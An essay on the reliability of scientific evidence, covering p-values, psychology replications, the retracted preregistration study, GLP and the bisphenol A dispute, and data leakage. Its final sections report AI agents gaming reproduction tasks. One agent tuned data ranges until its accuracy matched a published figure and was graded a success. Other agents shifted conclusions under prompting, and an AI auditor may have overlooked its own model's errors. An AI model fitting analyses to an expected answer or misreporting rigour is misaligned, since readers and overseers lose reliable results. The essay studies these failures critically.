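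Melton made the mistake about repetition in a 1962 editorial. This mistake makes a finding seem much more secure than it is. If the true effect in Oakes's scenario equals the observed one, an identical experiment has only about a 72% chance of reaching p < 0.05. If the true effect is smaller, the chance is lower.

The answers also suggest confusion more than a settled false belief. Rejecting the null hypothesis is wrong only if the hypothesis is true, so the statement about the probability of being wrong amounts to the statement about the probability of the null hypothesis. Yet 86% of Oakes's psychologists accepted the first statement and only 36% accepted the second. Some may have read the first as a clumsy description of the test's long-run error rate, in which case the 86% figure overstates the problem.

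The format of the questionnaire didn't cause most of the errors either. Haller and Krauss told their respondents that the statements might all be false. In 1995 Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum gave Israeli students a similar question with "none of the statements is correct" as an explicit option, and had them read a classic article warning against these errors. Only 13% chose the right answer. All these samples were small, and a questionnaire can't show how much the misreadings affected anyone's research. Still, Haller and Krauss's statistics teachers accepted 1.9 false statements on average, compared with 2.5 for students, so being trained to use the test, or even to teach it, gave little protection against overrating it.

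### What happened when others repeated the studies

The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published replications of about 100 psychology studies in 2015. Nearly all the originals had reported significant results. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, sets out how much the success rate depended on the definition of success:

- 36% of the replications were significant in the same direction as the original.
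- The replication teams judged that 39% had succeeded.
- For 47%, the original effect size fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval.
- 68% of the effects were significant in the original direction when the collaboration pooled the old and new data.

The first and last figures differ because a replication can miss the threshold and still support the original claim. If a smaller study finds an effect of the same size as before but with p = 0.10, it counts as a failed replication but strengthens the combined evidence. Some epidemiologists therefore prefer the pooled measure for deciding how much confidence a claim deserves. Here it probably overstates the support, because journals favoured significant results. The published originals therefore tended to overestimate their effects, and pooling keeps part of that error. The 36% is probably too low as an estimate of how many effects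 were real, because replications also miss real effects.

The choice of measure mattered as much in the SCORE programme's later replications. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got success rates ranging from 28.6% to 74.8%.

Replicability also varied by subfield. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* puts it below 30% in social psychology and at around 50% in cognitive psychology. Both subfields used the same 5% threshold, so a significant result was apparently weaker evidence in social psychology. Different base rates of true hypotheses, as in the example of the 2,000 hypotheses, or differences in power could explain the gap.

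In 2016 the American Statistical Association issued a rare formal statement on p-values. It warned that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, and that scientists should not base conclusions only on whether it crosses a threshold. The association also asked researchers to report fully how they had arrived at their analyses, but it did not ask them to stop using p-values.

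### The case for keeping a threshold

The association's restraint was reasonable, because the test is useful. In the example, 5% of all the hypotheses were true, compared with 34% of those that passed. A researcher who hopes for a certain result can find a pattern in almost any noisy dataset, and a threshold set in advance makes it harder to present every such pattern as a discovery. The tax-return advice in the 1974 manual was crude, but it addressed a real temptation. The surveys also don't cast doubt on the mathematics of the test, which is correct for the question it answers. Neyman and Pearson's version, with two stated hypotheses and planned power, avoids several faults of the null ritual.

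But this defence assumes that researchers choose their analysis without looking at the results. If a researcher tries five independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. In the example, the 1,900 false hypotheses would then produce about 430 significant findings instead of 95. Gelman and Hennig point out that researchers can hide such a search even from themselves. When journals insist on a threshold, they restrain wishful interpretation of a single analysis, but they also give researchers a reason to keep trying analyses until one is significant.

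### Preregistration as remedy and as badge

Preregistration addresses this weakness because readers can see in the filed plan which tests the researchers intended to run. *Replication concerns in sports and exercise science* describes two habits that preregistration is meant to curb: trying analyses until one is significant, known as p-hacking, and presenting a hypothesis invented after seeing the results as if it had come first. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects, as we would expect if the plans prevent exaggeration, but researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

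A filed plan helps readers only if someone compares it with the paper. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals. At least one reviewer mentioned opening the preregistration for only 14% of the articles, and only 5% of individual reviewers mentioned it. Some may have looked without saying so, but if most did not, they relied on the word "preregistered" in the paper when they should have relied on the plan. Some developers now propose AI reviewers that would also reward papers for including the word.

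Hullman also objects to treating preregistration as a requirement for good research. Analysing data in unplanned ways doesn't automatically invalidate the conclusions, because researchers can correct for the number of analyses they tried or describe the work as exploratory. A missing plan is therefore weak evidence against a finding, and a general requirement could discourage the exploratory work that produces many hypotheses.

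In November 2023, prominent advocates of preregistration published what looked like strong evidence for it. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported on a six-year project in which four laboratories tried to replicate one another's new discoveries. The laboratories used large samples, preregistration and open materials. Their replications succeeded 86% of the time, and the average effect was 97% as large as in the original laboratory's confirmatory test, compared with about 50% in earlier replication projects. Coauthor Brian Nosek directs the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. The center announced the paper in *the reforms are working*, but added that a replicable finding could still be flawed or trivial. UC Santa Barbara, home of one of the laboratories, listed preregistration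 among the project's "gold standard" practices.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer soon challenged the paper. Their first objection, quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), was that the design could not show that these practices caused the high success rate, because the project had no comparison group of laboratories working without them. The laboratories had also tested their hypotheses in pilot studies, which may have eliminated the weak ones.

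In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), Bak-Coleman and Devezer also showed that the project's original aim was to test for a "decline effect", not to measure replicability. The idea was that merely investigating a phenomenon could make it shrink in later studies. The project's authors found no support for this and moved most of those preregistered analyses to the supplement. The replicability analyses in the main paper were not preregistered, although the authors had stated that they were.

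The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, warned readers in December 2023 that it was considering the criticisms, and retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024), the editors list four concerns: misstatement of what the study was designed to test, missing preregistration, outcome measures and analyses selected with knowledge of the data, and incomplete reporting. All 17 authors agreed to the retraction because of incorrect statements about preregistration of the whole project. They disputed the other concerns, and the editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

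Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, supported the retraction after serving as a reviewer in the journal's investigation. The paper also said that its pilot studies were preregistered, but she found only a handful of those preregistrations. Before publication, two reviewers had complained about the lack of detail on the pilots. In a reply to her post, Gelman agreed that the problems were real but said many published papers have similar ones and never face retraction. He thought the higher standard the journal had applied might be fair for a paper about reforming science.

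The authors chose replicability as the main outcome when they already knew the data, so the 86% is weaker evidence than a preregistered test would have been. The laboratories may well have achieved unusually high replicability, and the retraction doesn't show that the 16 findings were false or that they would fail to replicate. A reader who trusted the 86% because the paper called its analyses preregistered gave it unwarranted credibility in the sense defined earlier, and in this case the procedure had not even been followed.

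Yet the critics could establish this largely because the project had left a public record. The original plan, which described the decline effect, was on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers file plans and data. Without it, Bak-Coleman and Devezer would have had far less to compare with the published paper. In Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *Highs and lows on the road out of the replication crisis* (2024), released six weeks after the retraction, Nosek said that research can be open to assessment without being correct, and that openness may at first expose more problems.

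## Good Laboratory Practice and the safety of bisphenol A

Psychologists can choose whether to preregister a study, but companies that want regulators to approve a drug, pesticide or food additive must by law document their laboratory and animal safety tests to a standard called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). A study that meets this standard has an audit trail detailed enough for an inspector to trace a figure in the final report back to the original observations.

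In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration relied mainly on a few Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) studies when it judged bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, to be safe. Many academic scientists had reported harm from BPA in studies that did not follow GLP. These scientists and defenders of the GLP studies then argued over how much good records support a study's conclusion.

### The fraud behind the rules

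At its height, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) in Illinois performed more than a third of all toxicology tests in the United States. In 1976 an FDA investigator, Adrian Gross, inspected the raw data from one of its drug studies because he thought the results looked unrealistic. He kept finding the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", and eventually learned that it marked animals whose bodies had decomposed too badly to examine. Staff had also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it. A former employee testified that he had watched a manager invent body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the rats. The FDA audited 867 of the company's studies and invalidated 618. In 1983 a jury convicted three former IBT officials of fraud.

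Myers, vom Saal and colleagues explain why such fraud was possible in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (2008). Studies from commercial laboratories usually went straight to regulators, without the peer review and replication attempts that academic researchers can expect for their work. Regulators therefore needed another way to tell whether the experiments had been done as described.

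The first US rules, FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (1978), work roughly as follows:

1. A named study director takes responsibility for the whole study and makes sure that staff follow a written, approved protocol.
2. Staff keep all the worksheets, notes and printouts that someone would need to reconstruct the final report.
3. A quality-assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work while it is under way. It also compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections.
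4. The laboratory archives its data and specimens and lets FDA inspectors see them. If it refuses, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application.

These rules make fraud harder, though not impossible, because anyone who fabricates a rat's weight must also fabricate a worksheet, and an inspector from another unit may notice that nobody is weighing the rats. The rules are also expensive to follow. In FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), the president of a large contract laboratory estimates that the cost of a long-term rat study had risen from about $80,000 to nearly $250,000 in three years, and attributes half of the increase to GLP.

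According to the same briefings, the quality-assurance unit did not have to check the scientists' calculations, and could trace a random sample of results instead of every number. GLP also didn't apply to independent researchers who published their studies in journals. When the FDA introduced the rules, it already allowed a company to submit such a study if the company could show that the research "was not compromised".

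### The studies of bisphenol A

Manufacturers use BPA to make polycarbonate plastic and the coatings inside food cans, and most people swallow small amounts of it. BPA acts as a weak oestrogen. Toxicologists normally look for the highest dose of a chemical that causes no observable harm and set a limit well below it. This works if harm grows with dose, but some endocrinologists think that hormone-like chemicals can have effects at low doses that disappear at higher ones. In several experiments, low doses of oestrogen before birth enlarged the prostate in male mice, while high doses had the opposite effect.

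Frederick vom Saal's laboratory at the University of Missouri reported an effect of this kind from BPA. Its scientists gave pregnant mice 2 or 20 micrograms (µg) per kilogram of body weight a day and found enlarged prostates in the male offspring. In 1999 two industry-funded teams, led by Cagen and Ashby, followed up with GLP studies in the same type of mouse and found no effect. In a later rat study funded by the Japanese health ministry, Ema and colleagues also found no effect.

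The FDA relied most on two larger studies from RTI, a research institute in North Carolina. Tyl directed both studies with funding from the chemical industry, and she describes their designs in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009).

| Study | Animals | Daily BPA dose per kg of body weight | Reported effects of BPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| vom Saal's laboratory | Mice, 6 or 7 male offspring per group | 2 and 20 µg, to pregnant mothers | Enlarged prostates |
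| Ema and colleagues | Rats, two generations | 0.2 to 200 µg, by stomach tube | None |
| RTI rat study | 30 of each sex per group, three generations | 1 µg to 500 mg, in feed | Lower body and organ weights from 50 mg; reproductive harm only at 500 mg |
| RTI mouse study | 28 of each sex per group, two generations | 3 µg to 600 mg, in feed | Liver changes from 50 mg; temporary effects on young animals at 600 mg |

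On these results, 5 mg was a safe dose for both species, thousands of times more than people usually take in. The FDA's draft assessment concluded that BPA was safe at current exposure levels. According to Myers and colleagues, the agency rejected the academic studies mainly because they had not followed GLP. *Biomonitoring Studies Should Be Used by Regulatory Agencies* (2010) estimates that the FDA and its European counterpart set aside nearly 1,000 studies in this way. Critics of the agencies wrote both papers, but in October 2008 a subcommittee of the FDA's own Science Board also disagreed with excluding so many studies for not following GLP.

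### Could the experiments have detected an effect?

Myers and colleagues argued that GLP certifies record-keeping but "specifies nothing about the quality of the research design" or the sensitivity of the tests. They overstated this slightly, since the rules do require trained staff and calibrated equipment. But scientists still choose the strain of animal and the outcomes to measure, and a laboratory can keep perfect records even if those choices are poor.

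Tyl objected that her critics had not discussed the role of studies that follow government testing guidelines, which are separate from GLP. The guidelines prescribe group sizes and the outcomes to measure, and laboratories test new methods on known chemicals before regulators adopt them. Her objection is fair, because the quality of the design depended on the guidelines. The critics therefore had to show that studies following them were not sensitive enough for BPA.

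Researchers can check whether an experiment is sensitive enough by including a positive control, a substance already known to have the effect in question. If the animals do not respond to it, the experiment probably couldn't have detected the effect of a weaker chemical. Cagen's and Ashby's teams gave some of their mice diethylstilbestrol (DES), a potent oestrogenic drug, and found that it had no effect either. A panel of the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, therefore rejected both studies as unusable. But Tyl points out that vom Saal had recommended the dose of DES, and that nobody had replicated the low-dose effect it was supposed to produce. If she is right, DES was not a suitable positive control at that dose, and the lack of response doesn't show that the mice were insensitive.

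The RTI rat study had no positive control. Myers and colleagues said that the strain of rat it used showed the relevant effects only when given at least 50 µg/kg a day of the oestrogen ethinylestradiol, more than 100 times the dose women take in contraceptive pills. Tyl replied that government scientists had detected oestrogenic effects in low-dose studies of the same kind of rat.

The RTI mouse study included a positive control, roughly 100 µg/kg a day of the natural hormone estradiol. Females given it reached puberty at about 21 days instead of 25 or 26, which showed that it worked. But Myers and colleagues thought a sensitive test would have needed far less estradiol. In several earlier experiments, BPA was about 1,000 times weaker than potent oestrogens, so they calculated that the study could not have detected an effect of BPA below 10 to 100 mg/kg a day. Tyl replied that she had chosen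 the estradiol dose for its wide range of effects, and that a tenth of it had been enough to increase uterus weight in young mice.

Her data also cast doubt on the critics' calculation. In her earlier mouse studies, 400 µg/kg or more of estradiol a day prevented pregnancy completely. If BPA in food were 1,000 times weaker than estradiol, 600 mg/kg of BPA should have prevented it too, yet the mice on that dose bred normally, probably because the gut and liver inactivate more than 95% of the BPA an animal swallows. That inactivation makes harm from small amounts in food less plausible, but it doesn't prove the study would have detected it. The critics could also cite more than 20 papers that reported effects of very low doses in the same strain of mouse.

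A stronger objection concerns the choice of outcomes. The RTI scientists weighed organs, examined stained tissue and recorded when animals reached puberty, all methods established by the 1950s. In one academic study that Myers and colleagues describe, ordinary staining showed no effect of prenatal BPA or DES on the prostate, but antibodies that marked particular cells revealed abnormal growth. A laboratory that used only ordinary staining would have missed this growth, even if it recorded its observations accurately.

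Tyl argued that regulators need outcomes with a known link to harm, and that an unusual pattern of cells may never lead to disease. Many of the academic studies also delivered BPA by injection or implanted pump, which bypasses the gut and liver. Both points are reasons to be cautious about applying those results to people who swallow BPA. But the RTI studies did not test behaviour beyond routine observation, so they could not settle the concerns about brain development. Ema's team did include behavioural tests and found no effects.

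### The prostates and the missing weeks

Myers and colleagues also noticed that untreated males in the RTI mouse study had prostates weighing more than 70 mg, whereas other laboratories reported about 40 mg at a similar age. They suspected that the technicians had weighed fat or neighbouring glands along with the prostate, an error that could hide a real difference between groups.

Tyl answered that prostates grow with age and that those of her mice were "well within the weight range" of published studies. Her table of those studies gives this little support, because the only weight above 60 mg comes from mice that were 77 weeks old, and hers were no older than 19 weeks. She had better evidence against disease or sloppy dissection, since microscope slides showed little inflammation and no stray tissue.

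In *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, vom Saal and Myers (2010) found that three different ages had been given for the same group of male mice. The original paper put them at about 14 weeks, Tyl told an FDA hearing that they were 24 weeks old, and her 2009 article gave 18 weeks. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, a reply to industry scientists, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) reported that a polycarbonate fire had released BPA into the RTI laboratory about three years before the experiments. They suggested that contamination might explain both the heavy prostates and the weak response to oestrogen, but they had no direct evidence that it did.

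A mistake about age in a published paper is embarrassing for a study whose main advantage was its records. GLP requires the laboratory to keep the raw data, so the ages should be easy to check, but GLP gives access to regulators and not to the public. In the psychology case, outside critics could open the original plan themselves, whereas vom Saal and Myers could only call for experts to review RTI's data.

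### The weaknesses of the academic studies

Tyl's side had good reasons to question the academic studies. Many used small groups, which makes chance differences more likely to look like large effects. Tyl lists several findings that later researchers could not repeat, including a report that BPA damaged the chromosomes in mouse eggs. Another paper, on mixtures of hormone-like chemicals, turned out to contain fabricated data. She gave these examples in answer to Myers and colleagues, who had argued that government-funded research faces stricter scrutiny than GLP studies because it must pass grant review and peer review and then faces attempts at replication. Peer reviewers also don't normally see a laboratory's notebooks, so they can't easily detect fraud like IBT's.

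Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), who worked for trade associations including the American Chemistry Council, centred their defence of GLP in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* on access to data. They pointed out that regulators can obtain every record from a GLP study and redo the analysis, while a journal article rarely provides enough data for that. In *Good Laboratory Practices*, Becker, Janus and colleagues (2010) noted that journals increasingly publish supplementary data, and welcomed this as a partial remedy because regulators could use the data to evaluate academic studies independently.

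Counting studies doesn't resolve the matter. vom Saal and Myers say that more than 200 government-funded animal studies found effects at low doses and that no industry-funded study did. Funding may partly explain this pattern, but academics often leave null results unpublished, as Tyl points out, and the two groups of studies measured different things. *Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* (2011) calls it "naive" to explain the pattern by funding when exploratory research and safety testing have such different aims. Few of the people arguing were disinterested. Industry had paid for Tyl's studies, and vom Saal was defending his own laboratory's finding.

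### What GLP compliance was evidence of

By the end of 2009 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Myers and colleagues did not want to abolish GLP for industry studies, and Becker and colleagues accepted that GLP compliance should not be the only criterion for choosing evidence. They still disagreed about whether a GLP study deserves extra weight.

The same check can have very different likelihood ratios for different claims. GLP compliance gives a regulator useful evidence that a laboratory really weighed its rats, since honest laboratories can pass an inspection more easily than dishonest ones. But it is almost no evidence that the rats could have shown an effect of BPA. The likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, because a well-documented study of insensitive animals passes as easily as a well-documented study of sensitive ones.

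This matters most for studies that find no harm. Such a result is good evidence of safety only if the experiment would probably have detected harm had there been any. Using more mice reduces the influence of chance, but it doesn't help if the scientists are measuring the wrong outcome.

The FDA had a legitimate reason to trust RTI's data more than a short journal article. It could have asked academic laboratories for their records, or given less weight to findings it couldn't verify. But it wasn't justified in leaving out studies of brain development, which the GLP studies it preferred had barely examined. GLP was designed to make fabrication harder, but the agency used it to decide which evidence on BPA to count.

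A small exercise suggests that experts who judge a study's quality directly can disagree with regulators. *Qualichem In Vivo* (2014) asked experts to rate two studies that had influenced European policy on BPA, including the RTI rat study. Their ratings contradicted the safety agencies' assessments of both. However, only 13 of the 64 scientists contacted agreed to take part, and those with strong views may have been more willing.

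### The CLARITY-BPA programme

The FDA and the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which funds much of the academic research, then tried to resolve the dispute with a joint research programme called CLARITY-BPA. The *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update* (2015) describes the two kinds of study the programme was meant to connect: guideline studies with validated outcomes, and small university studies with newer methods. FDA scientists ran a two-year GLP study of rats that received between 2.5 and 25,000 µg/kg of BPA a day. University teams used their own methods on animals and tissue from the same programme.

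In February 2018 the FDA published a draft report on its part of the research and said that the results supported the safety of authorised uses of BPA. Its scientists had found scattered differences between treated and untreated rats, but few of these differences grew with the dose, so the scientists mostly attributed them to chance. Several academic partners disagreed. They pointed to effects at the lowest dose, including more mammary tumours in one group from the FDA's own study, and to changes that university teams had found in organs such as the brain and prostate.

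Poor records could no longer explain the disagreement, because both sides were discussing rats with the same documented history. They disagreed about how to interpret an effect that appears at 2.5 µg but not at 250 µg. A hormone-like chemical might produce that pattern, but so might chance when scientists compare dozens of tissues at five doses. No amount of documentation could have shown which explanation was right. A new study in which researchers specified in advance the effect they expected at 2.5 µg would be a better test than further argument over the same rats.

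### Europe's new limit

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) changed its position much more than the FDA. In 2006, it divided the 5 mg/kg dose from the RTI rat study by a safety factor of 100 to set a tolerable daily intake of 50 µg/kg. For its 2023 reassessment, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health*, EFSA's experts appraised the validity of the animal studies directly, considering whether a study's design could have biased its result and whether the result was relevant to people. EFSA based its new limit on an increase in a type of immune cell in mice and set it at 0.2 ng/kg, 250,000 times lower than the 2006 figure.

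The reassessment shows how much a safety limit can depend on which studies and outcomes regulators accept. It doesn't prove that the academic critics were right, since they had argued about a different effect in 2008. Tyl's question also applies to the immune effect, because having more of one kind of immune cell is not itself a disease. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment rejected EFSA's figure and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher. In *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, Leist, Buettner and colleagues (2024) argue that risk assessors need criteria for the studies on which they base such limits. The European Union nevertheless acted on EFSA's advice and in December 2024 banned BPA from most materials that touch food.

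Regulators also need to know how much BPA people take in, and estimates of this have become less certain too. *Determining EDC exposure* (2026), a study of hormone-disrupting chemicals, concludes that the indirect methods many laboratories use to measure BPA in human samples have significantly underestimated exposure. The error was worst in the samples with the most BPA. Studies that compare highly exposed people with others may therefore have missed real differences in health, even if the laboratories followed their measurement procedures exactly.

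## Reproducible analyses with wrong conclusions: data leakage and an autonomous laboratory

In the bisphenol A dispute, critics feared that insensitive experiments had missed real harm. Studies that use machine learning often have the opposite problem, in which a faulty test makes a model look successful when it has learned little. Anyone who reruns the code will get the same wrong accuracy.

Researchers normally test a predictive model on data that it did not see during training, because they want to know how well it will handle new cases. Data leakage occurs when information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the model during training or testing. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort it into three broad kinds:

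- Researchers fail to keep the training and test data apart, for instance by using the whole dataset to choose which variables the model will use.
- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test data differ from the cases that the claim is about. One study of tissue images claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but tested the model on further images of patients from the training data.

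### A false accuracy that anyone can reproduce

Suppose a hospital has blood results from 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a disease and 900 don't. No two patients have identical results, and the results are unrelated to the disease, so no model can use them to predict it. Because so few patients are sick, an analyst copies their records until each sick patient appears nine times, which gives 900 records from sick patients and 900 from healthy ones. The analyst then shuffles all 1,800 records and uses half for training and half for testing.

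The model memorises the training records. If a test record exactly matches one of them, the model outputs that record's diagnosis. Otherwise it predicts "healthy".

The test half contains about 450 sick records and 450 healthy ones. The model gets a sick record wrong only if all eight of its copies also landed in the test half. The probability of that is about (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%, so the model gets about 448 of the 450 right. The healthy records match nothing, so the model correctly predicts "healthy" for all of them. Its accuracy is about 898 out of 900, or 99.8%.

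A new patient's results won't match any stored record, so the model will call every new patient healthy, including those who have the disease. But if the analyst posts the data, the script and the random seed, everyone who reruns the script will get 99.8%.

The script also contains the evidence of the mistake, because the line that copies the records comes before the line that splits them. If the analyst splits the data first and copies only the sick patients in the training half, the test half will contain about 50 sick patients whom the model has never seen. It will miss all of them. (Its accuracy will still be 90%, because most of the patients are healthy, which is a good reason not to judge such a model by accuracy alone.)

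Real models don't usually memorise so crudely, but leakage can inflate their scores too. The 2022 preprint *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* includes a simulation of 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace. The only input was a variable that was somewhat higher on average in the war cases. Even an ideal model could classify only about 69% of new cases correctly from it. Kapoor and Narayanan deleted some of the values at random and incorrectly filled the gaps using the training and test data together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

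### How common leakage is

The preprint listed 20 papers that had found leakage in 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security, and counted 329 affected studies. The published version listed 22 papers in 17 fields but counted 294 affected studies. By May 2024, the project's website, also called *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 papers from 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

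These counts cover only known cases, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all machine-learning studies have the problem. One review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 648. The counts also depend on how people read the underlying reviews. The preprint treated all 62 studies in one radiology review as affected, while the website counts 16. But Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

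### Civil-war prediction

Kapoor and Narayanan also checked the code themselves in one field, political science. Several papers there had reported that complex machine-learning models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They found 15 recent papers on civil war prediction that tested their models on separate data, and 12 of these papers came with complete code and data.

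They found leakage in four of the twelve papers, the only four that claimed an advantage for complex models. After they corrected the errors, the advantage vanished in three of them and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC in the fourth. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

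The most influential of the four was a 2016 paper by David Muchlinski and colleagues. It compared a random forest, which combines many decision trees, with three logistic regression models from earlier research. The preprint gives these AUC scores:

| Model | Published | Rerun of the shared code | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression (Hegre and Sambanis) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
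| Logistic regression (Collier and Hoeffler) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression (Fearon and Laitin) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.54 |

The rerun nearly reproduced the headline result, and the random forest still ranked first, although two of the older models' scores changed noticeably. Someone checking only computational reproducibility would have had little reason to doubt the main finding.

The error was in how Muchlinski's team filled in missing data. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the paper did not mention, and 70 of the 90 variables had no values there. The software that filled the gaps had access to the outcomes, so it could give one typical value to countries at peace and another to countries at war. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the outcomes the models were supposed to predict. The random forest benefited more than logistic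 regression because it can learn that peace goes with a narrow range of values, while logistic regression assumes that risk only rises or only falls as a variable increases.

One of the other three papers made a different mistake by using inputs that the dataset records only if a war has begun, such as the war's estimated duration. After correction, the accuracy of the paper's best model fell from 99.0% to 97.4%, slightly below the 97.5% from predicting that each country's outcome would be the same as the previous year's.

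### What the shared code achieved

None of these errors was visible in the text of the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan could find them, and measure how much they mattered, only because the authors had shared their code and data. They could not do the same for the three papers that lacked complete code and data, so we don't know whether those papers have similar errors.

But sharing did not lead anyone to the error quickly. Two other groups published critiques of Muchlinski's paper in 2019, and his team answered with revised code. According to the preprint, both versions of the code contained the faulty step, and neither critique had identified it.

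Sharing the data also spread the mistake. Muchlinski's team had released a dataset with the missing values already filled in, and two of the other three faulty papers reused it. One of those two was among the critiques, and its author disputed how the 2016 paper had tested its models but relied on the contaminated data. A reader who saw several papers report that complex models were better could easily have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

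Kapoor and Narayanan proposed a safeguard called a "model info sheet", with 21 questions about possible leakage. Researchers have to justify every input, for example, and explain why the test data represent the cases of interest. Rerunning the code does not provide these arguments, and reviewers can challenge a false answer more easily than an omission. However, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a wrong answer could give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can verify the sheet unless the code and data are available. The sheet is needed because computational reproducibility does not rule out leakage, but it still depends on that reproducibility.

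The corrected scores aren't proof that complex models can never predict civil wars better, and some of the test sets were tiny. One of the eight papers without leakage tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC was 0.85, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

### An AI agent that worked backwards from the answer

Those papers date from 2016 to 2019, when people still chose the methods and wrote most of the code. In more recent studies, AI agents have done the whole analysis, and they can make the same kinds of mistake. An agent that knows the expected result can also search for an analysis that produces it.

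An example is the AutoMat result that Twist and colleagues list as a failure of experimental design. The accuracy matched the target but came from the wrong subset of the data. AutoMat is a test for AI agents, and Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe the case in full in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* They gave agents 85 claims from ten materials-science papers to reproduce.

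In this case the claim concerned a neural network that predicts which phases (distinct solid structures) will form in a metal alloy. The paper reported that the network was right for about 89% of test samples within a certain temperature range. To check this, an agent had to select the samples in that range and run the network on them. It went as follows:

1. The agent loaded the correct network and wrote correct code to score its predictions.
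2. It did not know which of the 35 input columns held the temperature. It inferred the answer from the data and chose column 18, but the temperature was in the last column.
3. It tried several ranges of values in that column and kept the combination whose accuracy was closest to the published figure.
4. It reported an accuracy of 0.8894 on 8,411 samples.

The agent had found a group of samples on which the network was about 89% accurate, but had not shown that they were at the right temperatures. Its near-perfect match to the published figure was also weak evidence, because it had chosen the samples by how closely they matched. If that figure had been wrong, the same search might well have found a subset to support it.

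An AI evaluator then graded the attempt "mostly reproduced", which counted as a success. The evaluator had the correct procedure and detected the deviation, so it gave the attempt only 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour. But it gave 5 out of 5 for the accuracy of the result and 4 out of 5 overall. Anyone who looked only at the overall grade would have missed the low score for rigour.

This is one case, and most failures were less subtle. The best agent succeeded on 53% of the claims, and the most common fault was an incomplete procedure. The evaluator flagged circular reasoning, which includes tuning an analysis to match the published number, in 5% to 22% of runs, depending on the agent. Huang and colleagues caution that these labels are rough. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, which date from early 2026, so the success rates are probably out of date.

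The benchmark also doesn't measure how strongly an agent's successful reproduction supports a claim, because all 85 claims were ones that experts had identified as reproducible. To estimate the likelihood ratio, researchers would also have to give agents false claims and count how many they "reproduced".

Twist and colleagues suggest writing the choice of data and the experimental controls into the specification, so that software can flag a deviation even when the final number looks right. In this case, a rule naming the temperature column would have been enough to catch the deviation. Hiding the expected answer from the agent until it had finished would also have kept it from adjusting its analysis to match that answer.

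### Many AI analysts and one dataset

The AutoMat agent departed from a known procedure, but often there is no single correct one, and competent analysts can reasonably disagree. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with AI agents, using the referee data, a trial of AI-assisted programming, and American election surveys. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then chose its own methods and wrote reproducible code. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run and rejected those with clear faults, such as invented results. It passed 67% of the 4,946 runs.

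Even the runs that passed gave conflicting results. On the election surveys, some found that ideology and policy views were more closely linked among people who watched more television news, and others found the opposite. The agents had controlled for different variables and combined survey years in different ways. Anyone could have rerun either analysis and got the same number, but two estimates of the same quantity with opposite signs can't both be right about its direction.

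The instructions also affected the results. Some agents received a neutral prompt, while others were encouraged to look for analyses that supported the hypothesis. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest encouragement than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement and 23% of those with the neutral prompt, which reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that prior beliefs had a larger effect. Agents told to hold opposing views on a question often reported opposite conclusions from the same data.

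The auditor's reliability is uncertain. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models that did the analyses. With the neutral prompt, it rejected 5% of Sonnet's runs and between 19% and 29% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have been the best analyst, but an auditor may also overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

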